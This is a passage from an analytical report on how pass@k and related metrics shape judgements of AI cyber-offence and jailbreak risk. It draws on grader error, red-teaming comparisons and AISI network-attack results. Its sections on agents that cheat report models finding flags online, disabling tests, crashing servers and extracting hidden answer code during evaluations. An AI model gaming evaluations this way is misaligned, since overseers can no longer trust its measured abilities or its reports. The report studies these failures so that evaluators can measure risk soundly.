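| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 runs, the highest possible failure rate ranges from 1.5 times the lowest, for CodeContests, to over 2,600 times the lowest, for the larger model on MATH. With 64 runs, the highest is only about 3% above the lowest for both models on MATH, and the two rates are nearly equal in the other two cases. On GSM8K, a single problem with p = 0.0013 accounted for all the failures at 1,000 attempts, and every other problem had p above 0.2, a gap wide enough to distinguish the hard problem from the rest using the counts.

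These ranges are narrower than an evaluator could achieve in practice, because they assume that the evaluator knows the exact share of problems with each number of successes, as if there were unlimited problems of the same kind. They also treat any problem with no success in 10,000 attempts as impossible, including 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. Singh and Singh simulated evaluations of realistic size, with 16 runs per problem, and applied the simple bound with sampling error included. The typical 95% range went from practically zero to 42% for the smaller model on MATH, and to 90% for CodeContests. They describe a method that would do better by using all the counts, but they did not implement it.

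Tasks with p between 1/k and 1/n are a reason for caution because they are too hard for an agent to reliably solve even once in n runs, but easy enough to solve within k attempts. Singh and Singh show that these tasks do not determine the width of the range, so finding them is not enough to judge the uncertainty. When they kept the hard tasks fixed and changed only the success probabilities of 119 easy ones, the relative width at 16 runs changed by a factor of 28.

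The theorem also means that the advice to spread a fixed budget over many tasks applies less well when k is larger than n, because extra runs on each task then improve the forecast more than extra tasks do.

### Testing a forecast

Singh and Singh argue that the forecast depends on the model as well as the data, and that evidence for the model has to come from checked predictions. They do not conclude that evaluators should stop using power laws or Beta-Binomial models. A model that has predicted well on similar tasks may do so again, even though the counts alone cannot prove its assumptions.

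They checked the Beta-Binomial model themselves by fitting it to the counts expected from 64 runs per problem. For this test they assumed a small chance of success on problems with no recorded success, so the reference values differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Beta-Binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
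| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

The forecast failure rate for GSM8K is too low by a factor of about 200, because a smooth curve fitted to many easy problems gives almost no weight to one isolated hard problem. Measured as a success rate, the error is only 0.2 points (a forecast of 99.999% against a reference value of 99.8%), while the CodeContests forecast is off by 4.2 points. An error like the one on GSM8K would be negligible to an attacker who wants to break most targets, but it would matter to a defender who needs to know how many will resist.

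An evaluator can test a forecast by holding back some of the runs. For example, they could run a sample of tasks 1,000 times each, fit the model to ten runs of each, and compare its forecast with the pass@1,000 from all the runs. The evaluator should choose the model before seeing the held-back results, or the best of several models may have won by luck. The test should also cover as many attempts as the real forecast. A model that predicts 60 attempts correctly from ten runs may still fail at 1,000, because tasks with p near 0.001 have little effect on pass@60. Such tests are expensive for agents. At $20 a run, running 20 tasks 1,000 times each would cost $400,000.

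### Evidence from agents

The tests by Kazdan, Tironi, Singh and their colleagues used single answers to mathematics, science and programming problems or to harmful requests, rather than agents that take a series of actions. Brown and colleagues did measure one agent over many attempts at the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, running in a scaffold that let it search and edit the code. Each attempt was a complete, independent run. The agent solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250.

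These three figures allow a rough test. A power law through the first two predicts 64% at 250 attempts. A Beta distribution through the same two points, with α = 0.12 and β = 0.66, predicts 57%, very close to the measured value. The simple bound gives only a range from 30% to nearly 100%. At 1,000 attempts the power law predicts 73% and the Beta distribution 63%, but there is no measurement to show which is closer. The result favours the Beta distribution, but it comes from one agent on one benchmark. The figure for five attempts is also probably an average over all 250 runs, which makes it much more precise than five runs per task would be. The test therefore checks the shape of the curve, not how well the method works with scarce data.

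Larger sets of agent runs could support better tests. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) estimates pass@k directly for k up to 128, so a forecast from ten of those runs could be checked at 128 attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, so a forecast from five runs could be checked at 20 attempts. Both steps are much smaller than the step from 10 runs to 1,000 attempts.

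Forecasts for agents also depend on how many rounds of interaction each attempt allows, a limit that single answers don't have. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@k for a fixed number of rounds per attempt. A forecast made with a limit of 20 rounds applies only to that limit, because an attacker who allows 50 may have a different p on every task. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attackers who learn from their failures. Such attackers could succeed more often than forecast, even if the forecast had passed every test on independent runs.

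## Whether the successful run can be recognised

Pass@k counts an attempt as a success if the evaluator's grader passes it. The grader often has information that an attacker lacks, such as the correct answer or hidden tests. An attacker who has one good output among a hundred must find it with their own check. Pass@k therefore gives the attacker's chance of success only if that check is as good as the grader. The grader also makes mistakes, and these add up as the number of runs grows.

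### Successes that confirm themselves

In many attacks on computer systems, an attacker who has deciphered a message, opened an account or extracted a secret can see that the attempt worked. Wei and colleagues go further and treat the attacker's ability to recognise success in cybersecurity tasks as perfect. This is reasonable for a captured flag or an opened account, but less so for intermediate results. An agent may report a weakness that does not exist, and the attacker will not know until someone tries to exploit it.

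A laboratory protocol is much harder to check. An untrained reader can find a protocol that would fail as convincing as one that would work. Testing it takes time, materials and skill, and a failed test may not show whether the protocol or the person following it was at fault. A persuasive text is also hard to judge by reading, but a sender who can try several versions on a few hundred people each can compare the responses. Such a trial costs money and may attract attention.

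The same distinction applies to attacks on agents. An attacker knows that an attack worked if the hijacked agent sends them a file, but if the agent gives its user misleading advice in a private conversation, the result may be visible only to the evaluator's grader.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe a perfect, general check as a rare exception. They list reliable checks for programs with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numerical answers with a key, but note that even a test suite can pass a wrong program.

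### Choosing among graded outputs

Suppose the true quality of an agent's outputs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attacker scores N outputs and uses the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between the attacker's scores and true quality. If S is the attacker's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true quality of an output is:

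Q = μ + σ × (r × S + √(1 − r²) × Z)

Z is a standard normal draw, independent of S, for the part of quality that the attacker cannot see. Choosing the highest S raises its expected value from 0 to m, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It does nothing for Z, which still averages 0. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore:

μ + r × σ × m

The value of m is 1.54 for ten outputs and 2.51 for a hundred. For any N, m is N × ∫ x Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to compute this integral numerically. The table gives the expected quality for outputs whose quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

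| Correlation (r) | Chosen from 10 outputs | Chosen from 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.7 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

A hundred attempts are worth no more than one when r = 0, and about as much as six with perfect judgement when r = 0.5. An evaluator with an accurate grader would report an expected best of ten of 65.4 whatever the value of r. That score implies a gain over an average output twice as large as an attacker with r = 0.5 would expect to get.

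*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) derives the same relationship and compares it with results from a language-model judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with true quality, so it should have captured 27% of the gain available from perfect selection, but it captured 21%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to coarse scores and ties, which leave the final choice to chance.

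The correlation has to hold among outputs for the same task. A judge that gives high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones may have a high overall correlation but be unable to pick the best of ten attempts at one task. The formula also assumes the attacker judges exceptional outputs as accurately as ordinary ones. A novice who can spot an obviously bad protocol may not recognise an unusually good one.

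### Checks that pass some failures

When an output either works or does not, the attacker's check accepts or rejects it. Let a be the probability that a single attempt both works and passes the check, and s the probability that it passes at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of success for someone who makes N independent attempts at a task and uses one accepted output, chosen at random:

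(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that work, and more attempts don't change it. The second is the probability that the check accepts at least one output, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table assumes that p = 0.05 and that the check accepts every output that works.

| Share of failures that the check accepts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
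|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Rare successes suffer most. If p were 0.01, a check that accepted 1% of failures would limit the attacker to a 50% chance.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of different strengths write programs for two collections of short problems, and accepted the programs that passed each collection's original tests. They then graded the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

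Further attempts can also do harm if acting on a wrong output has serious consequences. Stroebl and colleagues awarded 1 point for a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for an accepted program that was wrong, and gave 0 if no program was accepted. With a deduction of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models analysed, even though no points were deducted for making an attempt. With a high enough deduction, it was best to make no attempts at all.

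They explain this with a simple model of task difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of problems as easy, with a success probability of 0.87, and the rest as hard, with a success probability of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply for someone who stops at the first accepted program.

| Attempt | Chance of stopping here with a correct program | Chance of stopping here with a wrong program | Share of programs accepted here that are wrong |
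|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |

Most easy problems are finished after one attempt. The remaining problems are mostly hard, and an attempt at a hard problem is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. But the best limit varies between models. For the Code Llama models, errors increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when wrong programs did little harm.

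Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics when they asked human experts to re-examine solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts judged 28% to be wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language models that reviewed solutions from the hardest group marked only 24% and 13% as wrong. An attacker who relied on a similar model would be too confident in a solution that took many attempts to find.

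Even a fairly accurate check can lose much of the benefit of repeated runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used 512 school-level mathematics questions with 32 answers each. A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time, and choosing with a perfect check raised accuracy to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the check's verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. A check that looked only at the answer's format achieved 21.3%, almost no better than picking at random.

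Someone who cannot check the answers can choose the most common one. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Iyengar found that this method's accuracy levelled off near 43% for a small Llama model, although at least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems. Bay and Yearick explain that the vote settles within a few dozen answers. If the most common answer is wrong, further attempts make it more likely to be chosen. Voting is also of little use for protocols or persuasive texts, where two good outputs may have few words in common.

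Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one made almost no difference there. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, taking the majority raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

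These limits assume that the attacker can use only one output. An attacker who can actually test several accepted outputs will do better. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculate that if a share η of the outputs chosen by an automated judge really work and the attacker can verify K of them, the chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴷ. With η = 0.5, five tests give up to a 97% chance. Their model excludes attacks where every attempt is easy to verify directly, the cases where pass@k needs no correction. If the output is a protocol that takes months to test, K may be 1.

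### False successes in the evaluator's count

The evaluator's grader can also accept failures. If it wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, an agent that can't solve any of the tasks will have a pass@1 of about 0.01, which most readers would regard as close to zero, but a pass@10 of about 0.10 and a pass@100 of about 0.63. Adding more tasks will make these figures more precise but won't correct the error.

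The error matters less when the agent has some ability. If p is 0.05 and the grader passes 1% of failures, the apparent success probability is 0.0595, which raises pass@10 from 0.40 to 0.46. False successes therefore distort the result most on the hardest tasks, where a single success is most likely to change someone's view of the risk.

Graded scores have a similar problem, because the highest grade is partly due to a generous grading error. Suppose again that true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the grader adds independent random errors, so its grades have a 0.8 correlation with true quality. The highest of ten grades will average 69.2, but the true quality of the run that received it will average only 62.3.

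A grader's error rate can depend on which model's answers it is grading. On the programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues used, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a larger share of weak models' accepted programs are wrong, because weak models write more wrong programs.

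### Agents that cheat

Some false successes happen because an agent finds a way around the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. An agent may find information that gives away the solution, or satisfy an automatic grader without doing the intended work.

CAISI, where both authors work, used a language model to search transcripts of its past evaluations for such cases. People then confirmed each successful case it reported.

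| Evaluation | What the agent did | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

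The search may have missed some cases, so these rates are minimums. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model it examined tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. More runs would mean more chances to guess correctly, although a sufficiently long and random flag would still be practically impossible to guess.

On CVE-Bench, several models used the same loopholes on particular tasks. Such clustering changes how false successes affect pass@k. If every run on each of 15 tasks had a 4.8% chance of a false success, about 39% of tasks would have at least one false success in ten runs. If the same number of false successes all came from three tasks, each of those three would almost certainly have at least one, but the share across all 15 tasks would be only about 19%.

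Whether cheating should count depends on the claim. An agent that crashes a server by flooding it with data has achieved something an attacker might want, but it has not shown that it can exploit the flaw. An agent that downloads a flag from a published walkthrough has shown little about what it could do to a target that nobody has written about.

The decision can change a result completely. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal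 information about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

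METR's measure is based on average success, but the same choice affects pass@k. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in one of ten runs and cheats successfully in three others. Estimated pass@5 is 0.50 if the cheating counts as failure, 0.71 if the evaluator discards those three runs, and 0.98 if it counts as success. An evaluator who counts it as failure assumes that the agent would not have solved the task honestly in those runs. One who discards the runs assumes that the agent would have solved it honestly as often as in the other seven, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck.

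### Reading the winning run

Evaluators can catch false successes by reading the transcript, the full record of the agent's output, its actions and the responses of its tools. If only one run in a hundred succeeds and its transcript reveals a grading error or a cheat, no success remains, however carefully the evaluator calculated the interval.

Checking for false successes by reading transcripts is usually practical, because only the runs that the grader passed need to be read. Suppose an agent with no ability attempts 100 tasks 100 times each, and the grader wrongly passes 1% of the runs. A reader then has to check about 100 of the 10,000 transcripts. If the reader catches 90% of the false successes, the share of tasks with an apparent success falls from 63% to about 10%.

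How many accepted runs an evaluator needs to read depends on the claim. To show that an agent can do a task at all, the evaluator can read accepted runs until one proves genuine. Estimating pass@k requires the correct number of successes for each task, so the evaluator must check every accepted run. If the grader rejects some real successes, reading only accepted runs makes the estimate too low, so it is worth checking a sample of rejected runs as well.

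Hamin and Edelman recommend using language models to help people review more transcripts. The models Rao and colleagues studied missed many of the errors that human experts found, so a reviewer should also read some of the accepted runs that the tool did not flag. Confirming only the flagged cases, as CAISI did, removes false alarms but does not reveal what the tool missed.

A transcript can also show whether an attacker would have recognised the success. An attacker can tell without a grader that a run succeeded if it ends with the agent logged in to the target. But if the run ends with a plausible protocol that only an expert could identify as correct, an attacker without that expertise could not have picked it out from the failures, even though the run shows that the agent can produce a correct protocol.

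## How the choice of measure changes judgements of risk

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

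AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer version, so a judgement about the model in use should be based on its 6 completions in 10 attempts.

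### Ten attempts at one network

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines complete and incomplete runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the other seven. Opus 4.6 never finished, so its average of 16 comes entirely from incomplete runs. In its incomplete runs, Mythos Preview therefore got only about two steps further on average than Opus 4.6. Most of its six-step lead comes from the three complete runs. Someone who saw only the averages might think Mythos Preview was just moderately better than Opus 4.6, and miss that it had completed runs, which no earlier model could do.

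The same completion counts can also support different conclusions, depending on the measure. The table shows several measures for three and six completions in ten attempts, with pass@k and pass^k estimated by counting selections of k runs.

| Measure | Three completions in ten | Six completions in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| At least one completion in three attempts (pass@3) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
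| At least one completion in five attempts (pass@5) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Three completions in three attempts (pass^3) | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Best run | 32 steps | 32 steps |

The newer version is twice as likely to succeed in one attempt. The two versions are almost equally useful to an attacker with five attempts, but the newer one is about 20 times better for someone who needs three successes in a row. Reporting only the best run would show no difference between them. All these differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals for three and six successes in ten overlap heavily.

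Best runs are especially hard to compare when models have had different numbers of attempts. AISI's chart of progress on this network shades the range from each model's worst run to its best. Beyond 10 million tokens, the range covers ten runs for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 but only five for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex. A model that finishes 30% of the time would finish at least once in 97% of sets of ten runs, but in only 83% of sets of five. Extra runs give a model no such advantage in the average lines on the same chart.

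AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. This is a claim about what the model can do, so three completions support it almost as well as six. AISI drew no such conclusion about well-defended systems because its simulated network had no defenders. After the later tests, AISI added that the results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

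The completion rate also depends on how many tokens each attempt may use. AISI stopped every attempt at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expects better results with a higher one. An attacker with a fixed budget can choose between more attempts and longer ones, but pass@k measures only the benefit of more attempts. In AISI's set of shorter security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on all six without the limit.

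### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One genuine success proves that an agent can do a task. Failures only put an upper limit on its probability of success per attempt, and even if that limit is low, an attacker who keeps retrying can have a high chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of failures needed to reassure a defender therefore depends on k. After n runs without a success, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At that value, k attempts would all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which equals 0.05^(k/n). The upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is therefore:

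pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

To lower this limit to 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. Lowering it to 50% takes more than four failed runs per attempt.

| Attacker's attempts (k) | Failed runs needed for a limit of 50% | Failed runs needed for a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 44 | 585 |
| 100 | 433 | 5,841 |

These numbers apply to a single task and hold only if no run succeeds and the attacker would use the agent in the same way as the evaluator. If a better scaffold or a longer time limit would raise p, even 5,841 failures with the original settings would give false reassurance.

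A finding of failure can quickly go out of date. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do.

Those three completions are stronger evidence that the capability exists than that it grew. If the first version also had ten attempts, the difference would not be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21), and the first version might have succeeded with more attempts. But the three completions were the first demonstration that any model could take over this network.

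A success proves a capability only if it is genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read the transcript of the successful run before they announce a new capability. Even a genuine success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of one in 400.

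Failures alone are weak evidence, so a developer who wants to show that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm needs a broader argument. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. This argument forms one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Failed runs can support the claim that a system lacks these capabilities, but the developer also has to defend the choice of tasks and settings.

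Evaluators can strengthen the argument by separately testing the skills that an attack requires. Hundreds of short runs may cost less than ten runs of a complete attack. If the model never shows a skill that every route to the target requires, the complete attack is unlikely to work. However, it is difficult to choose which skills to test. AISI notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model that fails a task that looks easy to a person may therefore still succeed at one that looks harder.

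### Safety thresholds and the number of attempts

AI developers set capability thresholds at which they commit to stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI explains why it decided that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Its evidence included two demonstrated attacks. In one, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the other, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

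This kind of threshold depends on whether a model can do something, and a verified success shows that it can, however many attempts it took. The number of attempts affects how much the attack would cost, and so how many people could afford it. A developer might reasonably choose different safeguards for a model that succeeds on the first attempt than for one that needs a thousand.

The decision is harder for a model that fails most of its tests. If the developer judges it by the share of tasks it solves at least once, the result depends on the number of attempts, k. Wei and colleagues list earlier cybersecurity evaluations that used values of k from 3 to 30. The table shows the share each value would give for an agent with the same success probability on every task.

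| Evaluation | k | Tasks solved if p = 0.05 | Tasks solved if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security exercises | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| NYU CTF, another set of security exercises | 5 | 23% | 5% |
| British and American institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 46% | 11% |
| Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 79% | 26% |

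Suppose a developer's threshold is solving half the tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt (p = 0.05) would be below the threshold with 12 attempts and well above it with 30. Choosing the number of attempts, k, is therefore part of setting the threshold, and a developer who chooses k after seeing the results can decide whether the model crosses it. The developer should base k on the attacker and the kind of target they have in mind.

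AISI reported its 2026 results on capture-the-flag exercises as average success rates. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On easier exercises, AISI compared models going back to 2022, averaging ten runs for the older models and five for those from GPT-5 onwards. Using fewer runs makes the newer averages noisier but doesn't bias them. If AISI had instead counted the exercises solved at least once, the newer models would have been at a disadvantage. A model with a 10% chance of solving each exercise on any given run would be expected to solve 65% of them at least once in ten runs, but only 41% in five.

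An average can still understate the threat from an attacker who retries. AISI also estimates time horizons for security tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts needs only a 15% success rate per attempt to have an 80% chance of completing a task. The relevant horizon for that attacker is therefore the length of task that the model completes 15% of the time, which will normally be longer than 16 minutes.

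The speed of progress may depend less on the chosen success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success rates. It revised the 80% estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The matching estimates in November are some reason to expect similar growth at a 15% success rate, but AISI did not measure growth at that rate.

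### Comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts

Comparisons can go badly wrong when one side gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in red teaming, where testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Its main example is methods of getting language models to comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually report an attack success rate for each method. Despite its name, this is generally the share of requests for which the attacker got a harmful answer, not the share of attacks that worked, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow per request.

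One earlier study concluded that a new method was more effective than an established one, based on success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to choose the most promising, and checked whether that one was harmful. For the established method, they generated one response. If a single response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

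They then repeated part of the study with two of Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. The earlier researchers had varied the settings that control how a model picks its words, and reported that some settings made it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all the settings, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the settings made the output more varied.

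These two results are compatible because more variety changed how success was spread across the requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average single-try success rate barely moved, but a small chance per try is enough when the attacker has 49 tries.

Plain repetition may match much more elaborate methods. An earlier study compared 17 methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per request. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best method had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The baseline, a single plain request, had a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the same plain requests 50 times each, using a setting that gave varied responses, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests.

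The 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, because different programs judged the responses. The models are also several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current models resist such requests. But for a model of any age, anyone who claims that a method works and reports its best result from 50 tries should first check how well 50 plain tries would have done. Similarly, if a developer tests a model with 50 tries before adding a safeguard and five afterwards, some or all of the drop in the success rate may come from the smaller number of tries.

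Equal numbers of attempts do not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce a harmful answer half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably less safe, though the two are equally safe.

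A high success rate also indicates risk only if the requests are harmful. In the study of 17 methods, the highest success rate against two OpenAI models, over 0.80, was for requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might break them in seven, and clearly would not in two. More attempts would have raised the success rate without revealing more danger.

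These criticisms apply to comparisons between rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof" by producing real examples of bad behaviour. If testers find a flaw on the 392nd try, the developer can fix it without knowing how often it occurs.

### Leads that disappear with more attempts

Even a fair comparison can give different results at different values of k. For example, further training gave Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model a clear lead with one attempt, but the lead was no longer statistically significant with five attempts and had almost vanished with 20.

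Agents' scores tend to converge in this way because, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that an agent has any chance of solving. Two agents that can solve the same tasks will eventually have the same pass@k, even if one usually succeeds and the other rarely does. Milletarì and Kundu ran each version of the model 20 times per task. Both versions failed every time on 35 tasks, and on many of the others both succeeded at least once.

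A lead that is no longer statistically significant may still exist, because estimates from 20 runs with k = 20 are very noisy. Here the two estimates were also nearly identical, which is better evidence that the versions had converged.

The trained version did better on average, but its observed success rate was lower than the original's on 126 tasks, higher on 291 and the same on 90. Some of these differences were luck, and only 164 were large enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Still, an attacker with one particular target cares about p for that target, and the model with the better average may be the worse choice.

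If these tasks had been attacks, a developer who compared the two versions only at k = 20 would have missed that the training had made the model more dangerous to targets that allow only one attempt.

### When dependability is the danger

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, however many fail. For many uses, the failures matter as much as the success. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries on long tasks can take a lot of time and computing. When failures matter this much, the average success rate and pass^k are better measures.

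Criminals can need dependable tools too. Customers of an automated fraud service expect it to work and may not know how to repair it when it fails. An intruder who returns to the same system every week and would lose access after one mistake needs every visit to succeed. If each visit has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten of ten visits succeed is 35%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 90%.

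Pass@k would hardly change if the success rate per attempt rose from 90% to 99%. An attacker with five independent attempts at a single visit would succeed at least once with probability 0.99999 at the lower rate and even closer to 1 at the higher rate. Once an agent usually succeeds, further gains in reliability show up mainly in the average and in pass^k.

The same arithmetic applies to long attacks in which each step depends on the one before, so a small gain in reliability per step can produce a large gain in complete attacks. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. Reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the completion rate. This calculation is simplified, because real steps differ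 in difficulty and an agent can often retry a failed step. Under its assumptions, a model that finishes 30% of the time would complete an average of 18 steps, whereas Mythos Preview averaged 22.

Differences in reliability may also explain why a model can look closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) released in June 2026. It performed about as well on short security tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but only about as well on the simulated networks as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. Another possible explanation is that long attacks require skills that short tasks don't test.

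In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the trained model improved more noticeably on pass^k than on pass@k at the same number of attempts. The training could therefore have been more useful to a criminal business that needed the agent to work every time than to an attacker who could retry. An evaluator who assumes that every attacker can retry would miss this increase in risk.

### Harm without an attacker

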